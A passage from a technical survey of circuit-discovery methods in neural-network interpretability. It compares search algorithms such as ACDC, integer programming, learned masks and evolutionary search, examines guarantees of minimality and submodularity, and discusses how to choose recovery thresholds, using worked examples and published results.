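The backward search in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* saves runs by testing the remaining elements in random order and accepting the first removal that raises the loss by no more than 1 percent. In the six-component example, it could remove A after a single test. The elements in that study are directions in the model's weights. In one five-layer transformer, the search kept seven directions, four that make up the textbook mechanism for the task and three that the researchers had not expected. With all seven, accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 94 percent for the whole model. Without the three unexpected directions, it fell to 59 percent.

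Testing each element only once reduces the number of runs much further. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, does this for connections, so it needs roughly one run per connection. The order of testing can affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks. ACDC also limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. Suppose such a search tests A to F in order and removes anything that lowers the signal by less than 2.5. It removes A, keeps B, C and D, and then removes E and F, which lower the signal by 2 and 1. That leaves a signal of 7, below the 80 percent threshold, although each removal was within the limit. To reach a chosen recovery with ACDC, a researcher has to try several limits and check the total each time.

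### Growing a connected graph from the output

When the candidates are connections, the highest-scoring ones may not form a path to the output. A connection between two early heads has no effect in a circuit if nothing carries its result to the output. The usual greedy method in the *MIB* benchmark avoids this by working backwards from the output. It adds the highest-scoring connections that feed components already in the graph, then deletes any parts left unconnected. This requires no model runs beyond those used for scoring.

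A greedy search that works backward from the output can miss a strong connection behind a weak one. Suppose one path from input to output has connections scoring 2 and then 5, and another has connections scoring 9 and then 1. If the circuit is limited to two connections, the search chooses the 5 over the 1, then adds the 2 for a total of 7, even though the other path would have totaled 10.

### Integer linear programming

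Integer linear programming finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of linear constraints. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it in place of the greedy graph search. If a(e) is the importance score of connection e, and x(e) is 1 when the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, the solver maximises

Σ a(e) x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k.

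Further constraints require every component in the circuit except the input and output to have at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. In the two-path network, the solver would find the path worth 10.

The benchmark uses two scores, both based on a curve of recovery against circuit size. The first is the area between the curve and 100 percent recovery, which is lower when the circuits match the model more closely. The second is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuits do the task better. For the first score, Nikankin and colleagues combined integer programming with a rule reserving a minimum share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. For the second, they combined integer programming with bootstrapping. They re-scored the connections on ten random resamples of the data and dropped those whose scores were not reliably positive or negative. The test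 results are below, with "names" standing for the "Mary" and "John" task.

| Model and task | Mismatch, greedy | Mismatch, integer | Performance, greedy | Performance, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
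| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B, science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

On each score, the combined methods beat greedy search in four of the six cases and did worse in the other two. Gemma on the names task was one of those two on both scores. Most of the differences are small.

Integer programming seems to account for little of the improvement. Nikankin and colleagues tested each change separately on the validation data. Integer programming alone beat greedy search in three of six cases on mismatch and two of six on performance. Bootstrapping alone improved performance in all six, and adding integer programming to it helped in three and hurt in three.

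Nikankin and colleagues report that the solver found circuits with much higher total scores, but that these were not much more faithful. They suspect that the scores do not reflect the connections' true importance. The six-component example suggests that the problem may also be that no fixed list of scores can represent an OR or an AND, so the set with the highest total may not produce the strongest signal. If the scores are the drops and there is room for four components, an exact solver would choose C, D, E and F, which have the highest possible total, 9, but an actual signal of only 6. If the scores are the gains, it would choose A, B, E and F, with a total of 11 and an actual signal of 7. The method also becomes slow as the number of connections grows, so Nikankin and colleagues could test it only on the benchmark's smaller models and a subset of its tasks.

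### Learned masks

A mask assigns each component or connection a number from 0 (ablated) to 1 (retained). Intermediate values are allowed during the search, so gradient descent can adjust all the numbers together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask value z on every connection. If an earlier component outputs y on the original prompt and y′ on an altered one, a later component receives

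z y + (1 − z) y′

from it. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only the masks. It minimises the KL divergence from the intact model plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. Bhaskar and colleagues found that connection masks alone had trouble removing enough, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing connections. At the end, they round every mask to 0 or 1.

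Learned masks can cope with C and D because neither has to be fully present or absent. Suppose that each mask value is the probability of retaining a component, and write a to f for the six probabilities. The expected signal is then

4(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) + 3cd + 2e + f.

The benefit of raising c is 3d, which is 1.5 when every mask is at 0.5 and grows as d rises. Training can therefore raise c and d together, whereas forward selection stalled. The benefit of raising b is 4(1 − a), which shrinks as a rises, so the penalty on size can eventually remove B. But if c and d both start close to 0, the benefit of raising either one is small.

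Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with ACDC and attribution patching on a varied version of the "Mary" and "John" task, with 96.6 percent of the connections removed.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching, top connections | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
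| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Both of the other methods did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Adding prompts barely increased Edge Pruning's running time because the number of training steps was fixed. The method also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, although this took 32 high-end graphics processors. On a logic task, a circuit of 1,041 connections scored 79 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for the full model.

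A mask flexible enough to find a good circuit may also produce one that the trained model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier learned-mask method on control networks with reset weights. With zero ablation, the method still lowered the KL divergence, and they concluded that it was somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Evolutionary search

The evolutionary search that van Breda and Acar ran on their equation-writing transformer needs no gradients or importance scores. It represents each candidate set as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component, and ablates any component whose number is above 0.5. In every generation it draws 40 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them on the model, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It also learns which combinations of numbers tend to score well, so in principle it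 could learn to keep C and D together.

The search minimises

size of the set + 100 × shortfall from the threshold,

adding up the shortfalls if there are several thresholds. In the six-component example, A, C, D and E would score 4, while A, C and D would score 3 + 100 × 0.1 = 13. The threshold is slightly soft, however. A shortfall of 0.01 costs the same as one component, so the search prefers a smaller set that misses by less than that.

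Van Breda and Acar ran the evolutionary search for 250 generations, or 10,000 candidates, then ran a backward pruning pass that rarely found anything more to remove. They compared this with a simpler backward search, which goes through the layers in order and drops any component whose removal does little harm, sweeping back and forth until nothing changes. The evolutionary search found a smaller set in 22 of 24 matched comparisons, tied in one, and found a set one component larger in the other. Its sets averaged 66 components, against 83 for the simpler search.

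This is good evidence against removing components in a fixed order. It is weaker evidence against backward elimination with re-scoring, which van Breda and Acar did not test. Reducing their 117 or so components to 65 that way would take about 4,800 evaluations, roughly half as many as the evolutionary search used.

### K-MSHC

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for a "minimum sufficient head circuit", but they use "sufficient" in a different sense. They leave the heads outside the set active and require that, when the whole set is ablated, restoring any K of its heads brings performance back above a threshold.

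With K = 1, A and B meet this requirement. Ablating both lowers the signal from 10 to 6, and restoring either one brings it back to 10. C and D do not meet it, because restoring only one of them has no effect. The definition therefore favours groups of interchangeable heads, which is useful for finding redundancy but does not show that a set can do the task with everything else ablated. Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to satisfy. Any set of exactly K heads passes, because restoring all K gives back the full model. The definition is informative only if the model also performs poorly without the set, a further property that Chowdhary and colleagues list.

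The search first ablates five neighbouring layers at a time and takes the heads in the most sensitive quarter of the layers as candidates. It then ablates all the candidates and restores random groups of them, starting with groups half the size of the pool. If the worst of ten groups falls below the threshold, the search discards every head in that group. Otherwise it halves the group size, until it reaches K. This takes far fewer runs than testing every head, but it can discard a useful head whose partner was not in the same group.

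Chowdhary and colleagues applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with K = 10. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell correct from incorrect examples using the model's final internal state. For arithmetic, accuracy was 99 percent in the intact model and 55 percent without the sensitive layers. The threshold was about 66 percent, which is only a quarter of the way from 55 to 99. The selected heads varied somewhat across 20 repeated searches, and they suggest that several different sets may perform the same function.

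### Build forward, then prune backward

For a few hundred components, the best approach is to build a set that is too large and then shrink it. The researcher restores components in order of their drops until the set passes the threshold, then runs backward elimination on that set alone, re-scoring after each removal.

In the six-component example, the forward stage gives C, D, E, F and A, with a signal of 10. Removing F leaves a signal of 9, the highest after any single removal. Removing another component would lower the signal to 7 or less, so pruning stops at four components. Starting from the gain ranking or from forward selection also leads to four.

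This method needs fewer runs than backward elimination because it prunes a small set instead of the whole model. Suppose the forward stage restores 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and pruning reduces them to 20. The forward stage takes 176 runs per prompt and the pruning takes 275, for a total of 451, compared with 10,252 for backward elimination from the full model. If the ranking is so poor that the forward stage restores nearly everything, the method becomes ordinary backward elimination and takes about as many runs. For tens of thousands of connections, even the pruning stage may be too slow, and a learned mask is the better choice.

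Pruning can only remove components that the forward stage restored, so it can't replace two of them with a single better one that was left out. Restoring more components after reaching the threshold gives pruning a larger set to work from. In the same example, restoring 40 heads instead of 30 would raise the total to 816 runs.

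## How close the result is to the smallest possible set

Pruning reduced every set in the six-component example to four components, the minimum. In a real model nobody knows the minimum, so it matters what each search rule guarantees by itself.

### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality for sets that pass a chosen test, such as reaching 80 percent recovery.

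A network of six nodes that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, illustrates the grades. Node v₁ outputs x₂, nodes v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, and v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two bits differ. Node v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR, so equal outputs cancel in pairs and only x₂ is left. A set of nodes passes if it gives x₂ on every input.

| Grade | Requirement, besides passing the test | Example |
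|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it fail | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing set in the whole model is smaller | v₁ |

Removing any single node from the set {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes its output wrong. The output becomes 0 without v₁, and x₁ XOR x₂ without v₂ or v₃. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the correct output, x₂, on its own. The set {v₂, v₄} also gives x₂, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂. Neither of its nodes does so alone, yet the set is still twice the size of the smallest one, {v₁}.

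Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a set that is only quasi-minimal. That is a mistake, since removing any one of those five nodes changes the output. The full network is a correct example because removing v₆ leaves the output unchanged.

### What a prefix set guarantees

The adding stage stops as soon as the components added so far reach the threshold. If that takes k components, the first k − 1 fell short, so removing the last one added makes the set fail. The set is therefore quasi-minimal, but this does not show whether removing any of the other k − 1 components would also make it fail. The same is true of forward selection.

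The set that the search finds can be much larger than the smallest possible one. Suppose that two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads can each raise the lead of "Mary" by 10, that having both adds no more than having one, and that the other 142 heads each add 0.01. The floor is 0 and the full lead is 11.42, so an 80 percent threshold requires a lead of about 9.14. Removing one strong head causes no drop because the other is still there, so both rank last. The search restores all 142 weak heads first, which raises the lead to only 1.42, and then passes the threshold when it adds a strong head. It returns 143 heads, although either strong head would have been enough alone.

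Quasi-minimality is a weak requirement, so a search can meet it with very few tests. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, describe a method that repeatedly halves a list of components. On a ranking of 144 heads, eight tests are enough to find a prefix that passes but fails without its last head. This may not be the shortest prefix that passes if adding heads sometimes lowers recovery.

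### Monotonicity

A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. Under such a test, a single backward pass gives a subset-minimal set. The pass tries each component once, in any order, and removes it if the remaining set still passes.

Hadad and colleagues prove by contradiction that, under monotonicity, the result contains no smaller passing set. Suppose it did, and let c be a component that is in the result but not in the smaller set. When the search tested c, the current set without c still contained the whole smaller set, so it passed by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in the result.

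If monotonicity holds, a single pass could replace re-scoring, which would cut the previous section's estimate for pruning 30 heads to 20 from 275 runs per prompt to 30. Re-scoring may still lead to a smaller set. Without monotonicity, re-scoring until no single removal passes the test guarantees only local minimality. A single pass doesn't guarantee even that, because a component kept early on may become removable later.

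Adding a component that suppresses the target, such as head 10.7 or 11.10 in GPT-2 small, can lower recovery, which violates monotonicity. Suppose one helpful head restores the target's full lead. Adding a head that lowers the lead by the same amount takes recovery from 100 percent to 0, and a second helpful head can then bring it back to 100 percent.

Hadad and colleagues show how a suppressing unit can stop a backward search before it reaches the smallest set. In a simplified form of their example, three units p, q and r each output x, and the network computes p − q + r, which equals x. Removing p or r gives 0 and removing q gives 2x, so no single removal preserves the output. Removing p and q together does preserve it, but a search that tests one removal at a time keeps all three units. A one-sided threshold avoids this problem because an output of 2x passes. A search for a set that matches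 the model's output can't use such a threshold, because it must also reject outputs that are too large.

A researcher can look for violations of monotonicity by continuing to restore components after the search reaches the threshold. If recovery later drops below the threshold, the test is not monotonic. If it never does, that is only weak evidence that the test is monotonic, because the recovery curve covers at most 145 of the 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads.

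### Diminishing returns

Forward selection has guarantees of its own, provided that the measure never falls when a component is added and that returns diminish. Diminishing returns, or submodularity, means that a component never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If S is contained in T and c is outside both, then

m(S with c) − m(S) ≥ m(T with c) − m(T).

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, with the floor at 0, forward selection of k components then achieves at least

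1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of what the best set of k components achieves. This share is always above 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

Suppose some set of k components reaches a value V and the current set is still below V. Adding all k to the current set would close the gap, so under diminishing returns one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Forward selection adds a component at least as good as that one, so each addition leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap.

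The same reasoning limits how many heads forward selection needs to reach a threshold. If ten heads can restore the full signal, each addition shrinks the gap by at least a tenth of its current size, so forward selection reaches 80 percent with at most 16 heads and 90 percent with at most 22. *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (Chen and Crawford, 2023) gives the general form: reaching a share 1 − ε of the target takes at most about ln(1/ε) times as many components as the smallest set that reaches the whole target. This comparison favours the greedy search, which has to reach only 80 percent while the ten heads reach 100. The smallest set that reaches 80 percent may have well under ten heads.

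Wolsey's theorem (1982) compares the set that forward selection finds with the smallest possible set that reaches the same target. If a measure takes only whole-number values up to M, forward selection reaches M with on the order of k log M components, where k is the smallest possible number (*Few Cuts Meet Many Point Sets*, 2018). Recovery can take fractional values, and Wolsey's bounds are weaker for such measures. algnotes' online explanation of the theorem, *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization*, calls these weaker bounds not fully satisfying.

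None of this applies to a set made by taking the top heads from a fixed ranking. Suppose ten interchangeable heads each have a gain of 4 but add nothing to one another, and nine independent heads each have a gain of 3.9. The top ten heads by gain reach a total of 4, while one interchangeable head and the nine independent heads reach 39.1, the most any ten can reach.

An AND pair breaks the condition for forward selection too, because its second member adds nothing without the first but adds the pair's whole effect once the first is included. OR pairs don't cause this problem.

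The guarantee weakens as the gains depart further from diminishing returns. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint via the Greedy Algorithm* (2026) describes a standard measure of this departure, the submodularity ratio γ. For a group of components added to a starting set, the ratio is the sum of their separate gains divided by their joint gain, and γ is the lowest such ratio over all groups and starting sets. When γ is between 0 and 1, forward selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value possible with the same number of components.

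A perfect AND pair has separate gains of 0 and a joint gain of 3, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee. The two heads in the ranking section, one that identifies the repeated name and one that writes the answer, have separate gains of 0 and 1 and a joint gain of 3, so a model that contains them has a γ of at most 1/3 and a guarantee of at most 28 percent. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) gives a guarantee of γ itself, at most 33 percent here, if returns never diminish.

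Real models can be worse than that. Taken at face value, Chen, Zhu and colleagues' figures for an AND pair in GPT-2 small give a ratio of (0.02 + 0.04) / 0.50 = 0.12, and a guarantee of only 11 percent. Forward selection may do much better in practice, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

### How hard the smallest set is to find

Non-greedy methods face this difficulty too. Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as components and removing them by zero ablation. Given a network, an input and a number u, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network.

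This task is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the task belongs to a class thought to be harder still, partly because checking a proposed circuit then means searching through all the inputs. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

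Guaranteeing a close approximation is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, as well as ones that can come within any chosen percentage of it by using more computing time. Their results don't rule out an efficient algorithm that never returns more than, say, twice the minimum. Their study leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

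"The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" argues that its results explain the mixed record of ACDC, the algorithm that removes one connection at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can be useful even when they contain many unnecessary parts.

These worst-case results describe how the difficulty grows with size, so they don't show that the search is infeasible for one trained model with 144 heads. Training might produce networks in which small circuits are easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also assume that the circuit must give the same output as the network, while a recovery threshold allows the outputs to differ somewhat. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of this allowance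 to future work.

The same mathematical properties separate easy problems from hard ones when explaining a model's prediction by its input features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of input features that are enough to keep the prediction the same with some chosen probability. For a single input, fixing one more feature at its true value can lower that probability, so the test is not monotonic, and finding even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard. Averaged over a fixed dataset, the probability never falls as features are added, and a subset-minimal set can be found in polynomial time. Averaging over prompts doesn't make the test for circuits monotonic, because adding a head that suppresses the target output can still lower the average.

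### Bounding the minimum from below

A researcher can sometimes prove that a set is close to the smallest possible size without finding the smallest set. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets. Under a monotonic test, a blocking set is any group of components whose removal from the full model makes the model fail. Every passing set must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If a passing set contained none, all of its members would remain after the removal. By monotonicity, the remaining components would then pass, even though by definition they fail.

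Suppose the model fails without head P, without the pair Q and R, and without the pair S and T. Any passing set must contain P, at least one of Q and R, and at least one of S and T, so it has at least three heads. A set that shares a member with every blocking set on a list is called a hitting set, and the size of the smallest one is a lower bound on the size of any passing set. If the list contains every blocking set, the smallest hitting set is also a smallest passing set. If the list is partial, the researcher can test the smallest hitting set, and if it passes, it is cardinally minimal. In the six-component example, the blocking sets with one or two members are enough to prove that four is the minimum.

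Hadad and colleagues combined this with a strict test of faithfulness. The test relies on a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They ran the model and the circuit side by side and used the verifier to prove that their logits for the right class never differed by more than a set tolerance, for any image very close to the original. For the runway images, where the network predicts a number, they compared the predictions instead. They compared a backward pass that used this test with one that checked only the original images.

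| Images | Candidates | Size, ordinary test | Ordinary circuits that also held for all nearby images | Size, certified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 |

The certified circuits held for all nearby images by construction, since the search made only removals that passed verification. The ordinary circuits were smaller because they had to pass an easier test. On the digits, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average certified circuit from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. The smallest possible set therefore depends on the test it has to pass. Certification took about ten minutes per digit circuit, compared with 0.3 seconds for the ordinary search.

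Hadad and colleagues computed lower bounds only for the digit network, using 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than its bound, as the theory predicts. Some circuits from the backward pass matched their bounds, and some hitting sets passed the test themselves, so these circuits and hitting sets are the smallest possible. A greedy search can therefore find the true minimum, at least in a small network.

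Their test is an unusual way to check whether a subset is sufficient, however, because the removed neurons kept most of their information about the digit. Their replacement values came from images that differed from the original by at most 0.012 in any pixel. In one case the empty circuit passed, and the researchers excluded it. The certified minima are the fewest neurons that have to be protected from small disturbances, which may be far fewer than the number needed to produce the answer with everything else ablated.

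The monotonicity proof for this test also assumes that activations from different images can be combined freely, and that a retained neuron's output stays the same as in the intact model even when neurons that feed into it are replaced. These are strong assumptions, and either can be false in a network with several layers.

The other obstacle is scale. The 34 neurons form 6,579 groups of up to three, and Hadad and colleagues needed thousands of verifier calls per image, spread over 14 parallel processes. GPT-2 small's heads form 497,784 such groups, and its roughly 32,500 connections form almost 6 trillion. Verifiers also still work poorly on transformers. For heads, a researcher could replace the verifier with ordinary runs of the model, since half a million runs per prompt is feasible for a model this small. The bound would hold only for the chosen prompts, and only if the test is monotonic.

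Redundancy would also weaken the bound. In GPT-2 small, neither the three name movers nor their eight backups would be a blocking set at an 80 percent threshold with a floor near 0, because each group can compensate for the loss of the other. All eleven heads together would form a blocking set, but a search limited to groups of three would not test it.

### When to write "minimal"

A prefix set or the output of forward selection is sufficient, but the search doesn't show that it is minimal. After backward elimination, a researcher can say that removing any single component would make the set insufficient. The word "minimal" is best kept for subset-minimal sets, which have no sufficient proper subset, and the claim should come with the threshold, measure, ablation and prompts.

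Testing every smaller subset of a small set can show whether the set is subset-minimal, whether or not the test is monotonic. The eight heads that García-Carrasco and colleagues restored for the acronym task have 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so 254 runs per prompt would show whether any of them does as well as all eight. A set of 20 heads would need about a million runs per prompt.

Calling a set the smallest means that no smaller set anywhere in the model would work. Testing this directly for those eight heads in GPT-2 small would take about 230 billion runs per prompt. A researcher can instead use a test known to be monotonic to prove a lower bound equal to the set's size. If the proven bound is lower than that, the researcher can report both numbers, for example "eight heads, with a proven minimum of at least five".

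## Choosing the recovery threshold

The minimum size of a set depends on the test it has to pass, and the threshold is the easiest part of that test to change. Tigges and colleagues used 80 percent, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used 85, and Draye and colleagues used 90, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer any of these numbers.

### The shape of the curve

The recovery curve plots recovery against the number of components in the set. A search that adds components one at a time produces this curve without extra computation. A steep rise can mean that the search has added a strong component or that it has just completed an AND pair. On a plateau, the latest additions contribute little, either because they don't matter or because their partners are still missing, so a plateau doesn't prove that the search has found everything important. In the six-component example,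 the fifth component in the gain ranking adds nothing, but the sixth raises recovery from 70 to 100 percent.

A threshold is easy to defend when the recovery curve has one sharp bend, because a wide range of thresholds then gives the same circuit. Suppose seven heads recover 70 percent, eight recover 92 percent, and the next 40 add only 3 percentage points. Any threshold from 71 to 92 percent gives the same eight heads.

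Many curves have no such bend. Suppose every ten additional heads halve the remaining shortfall, so that

recovery = 1 − 2^(−k/10)

with k heads. Reaching 80 percent takes 24 heads, 90 percent takes 34, 95 percent takes 44 and 99 percent takes 67. Halving the shortfall always costs ten more heads, so nothing about the model changes at any of these points.

A plot of this curve still seems to bend. One common rule places the bend where the curve is farthest above a straight line between its two ends. This rule puts the bend at 33 heads and 90 percent recovery if the plot covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but at 18 heads and 71 percent recovery if the plot stops at 50 heads. The bend is no reason to choose a threshold, because its position depends on how many heads are plotted.

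### The case for 80, 90 or 95 percent

In GPT-2 small, for example, these percentages of the full lead of "Mary" over "John" correspond to the following odds if the floor is 0.

| Recovery | Lead of "Mary" | Odds over "John" | Probability of "Mary" between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 80% | 2.85 | 17 to 1 | 94.5% |
| 90% | 3.20 | 25 to 1 | 96.1% |
| 95% | 3.38 | 29 to 1 | 96.7% |
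| 100% | 3.56 | 35 to 1 | 97.2% |

At 80 percent recovery, the model's choice between the names is already close to its usual one, at least on a prompt with an average lead. The best argument for this threshold is that the set is small enough to study, and the components it leaves out would mostly raise the probability of an answer the model already gives.

The argument for a 95 percent threshold is that a lower one can leave out a substantial component. If adding components never lowers recovery, every passing set must contain any component whose individual drop exceeds the allowed shortfall. In the six-component example, an 80 percent threshold allows a shortfall of 2, so only C and D, with drops of 3 each, must be included. The set A, C, D and F passes at this threshold without E, which supplies a fifth of the signal. A 90 percent threshold also requires E, and a 95 percent threshold requires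 F as well.

High thresholds also need more data. Suppose recovery varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. An average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of 4 points, too large to distinguish 90 percent from 95 reliably. The standard error would be 9 points with 20 prompts, the number Draye and colleagues used for their curves, and 1 point with 1,600.

The main reasons to use 90 percent are that it lies between the other two thresholds and makes results easier to compare with published ones. Thresholds can vary even within one study. For graphs of learned features, Draye and colleagues used two other thresholds, keeping the features that accounted for 80 percent of the contribution to the logit and the connections that accounted for 95 percent of the total effect. Both percentages are shares of summed contributions, not measures of how much of the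 output the retained set recovers.

### Sweeping the six-component example

The table gives the number of components at each threshold. The last column gives the number left after backward elimination prunes the prefix set from the drop ranking.

| Threshold | True minimum | Prefix, by drop | Prefix, by gain | Forward selection | Backward elimination | Prefix by drop, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
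| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 or 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 or 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 or 6 | 5 | 5 |

The drop ranking does worst at 60 percent. Its prefix set is C, D, E and F, which gives a signal of exactly 6. This set omits both A and B, the pair that contributes most in the model, so a researcher who published it would describe a mechanism without its main part. The smallest sets at this threshold are A with E and B with E. The prefix set is twice as large as either and shares only E with them.

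No rule is best at every threshold. Forward selection finds the minimum at thresholds up to 70 percent, but above that it stalls at C and D. Backward elimination finds the minimum at 70 percent and above, but at 50 and 60 percent it gets stuck at three components because it has removed E and kept C and D.

With pruning, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 percent shrinks the set from four components to three. At 60 percent, the adding stage stops before it reaches A, and pruning can't remove any of C, D, E or F. At 70 percent, the adding stage has to restore A, which makes E and F unnecessary, so pruning removes them. The set at a higher threshold may therefore not contain the set at a lower one, and may even be smaller.

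The threshold also affects whether some components appear in the set at all. At 70 percent, one of the smallest passing sets is A, E and F, which leaves out C and D, but at 80 percent every passing set contains both C and D.

### Sweeps in trained networks

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. They then removed neurons from one layer by backward elimination, using the loss on the training examples to choose which neuron to remove next and accuracy on other examples to decide where to stop. The table shows how many neurons were left, averaged over five training runs.

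| Network | Neurons in the layer | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | Two points below the network's own accuracy | One point below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4,096 | 111 | 140 | 249 | 364 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2,048 | 58 | 73 | 97 | 128 |
| Perceptron with decaying gains | 2,048 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The transformer starts at 100 percent accuracy, so its last two columns correspond to 98 and 99 percent. Halving its error rate from 10 to 5 percent took 29 more neurons, and halving it from 2 to 1 percent took 115 more. Depending on the threshold, the circuit could have 111 neurons or 364, and these four numbers give no reason to prefer either size.

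In the third network, every neuron has an adjustable multiplier, or gain, that shrinks unless training maintains it. Training therefore concentrates the computation in very few neurons. The number of neurons needed barely changes as the threshold rises from 90 percent accuracy to 96.2 percent, one point below the network's full accuracy of 97.2 percent, so the choice of threshold matters little for this network.

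The order of removal matters as much as the threshold. When Sager and colleagues removed the transformer's neurons starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, they needed 258 neurons for 95 percent accuracy, compared with 140 using a better order. Raising the threshold to 98 percent with the better order increased the number of neurons by about the same amount.

A smaller ambiguity arises when the accuracy curve crosses the threshold more than once. Sager and colleagues counted the neurons left just before accuracy first fell below 95 percent. Counting the smallest set that still reached 95 percent instead lowered the ordinary perceptron's count only from 73 to 71.

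Draye and colleagues set their threshold on the logit difference. On a prompt that asks the model to copy a sequence of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads to recover 90 percent of that difference, while the version they retrained to use sparse attention needed 9. On their other tasks, retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, the links between tokens inside the heads. The drop in edges is partly a direct result of the retraining, which switched off more than 99 percent of them, so the drop in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated.

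ACDC's threshold limits the damage from each removal, measured here by KL divergence. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. They kept only those for which no other threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a closer match to the model, but this left several. Moving one step from the threshold they chose changed the circuit's size by a factor of 2 to 3. Near that threshold, size was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, with no sign of a bend in the curve.

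Their main conclusion was much more stable than the size. They measured how much connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies, and this share changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. They also chose the limit on a separate mixture of words and used it for every frequency, so they could not have tuned it to create differences. A study that needs a threshold can copy both precautions.

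### Thresholds on accuracy

Accuracy can stay flat over a wide range of set sizes and then collapse, because the model's answer changes only when the correct answer's lead over the alternatives reaches zero. Where accuracy is flat, the stopping point depends partly on chance.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a language model in rounds to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Each round cuts the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original outputs. The search accepts a cut only if accuracy stays within five points of the full model's and general language ability does not suffer much. Senthil Kumar repeated 23 of these searches with the same settings and random seed, and most gave the same number of connections as before. But on the "Mary" and "John" task in Qwen3-4B, the circuit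 went from 18 connections to 67 at matched accuracy. Another circuit, with 12 connections, contained a set of 3 that also passed.

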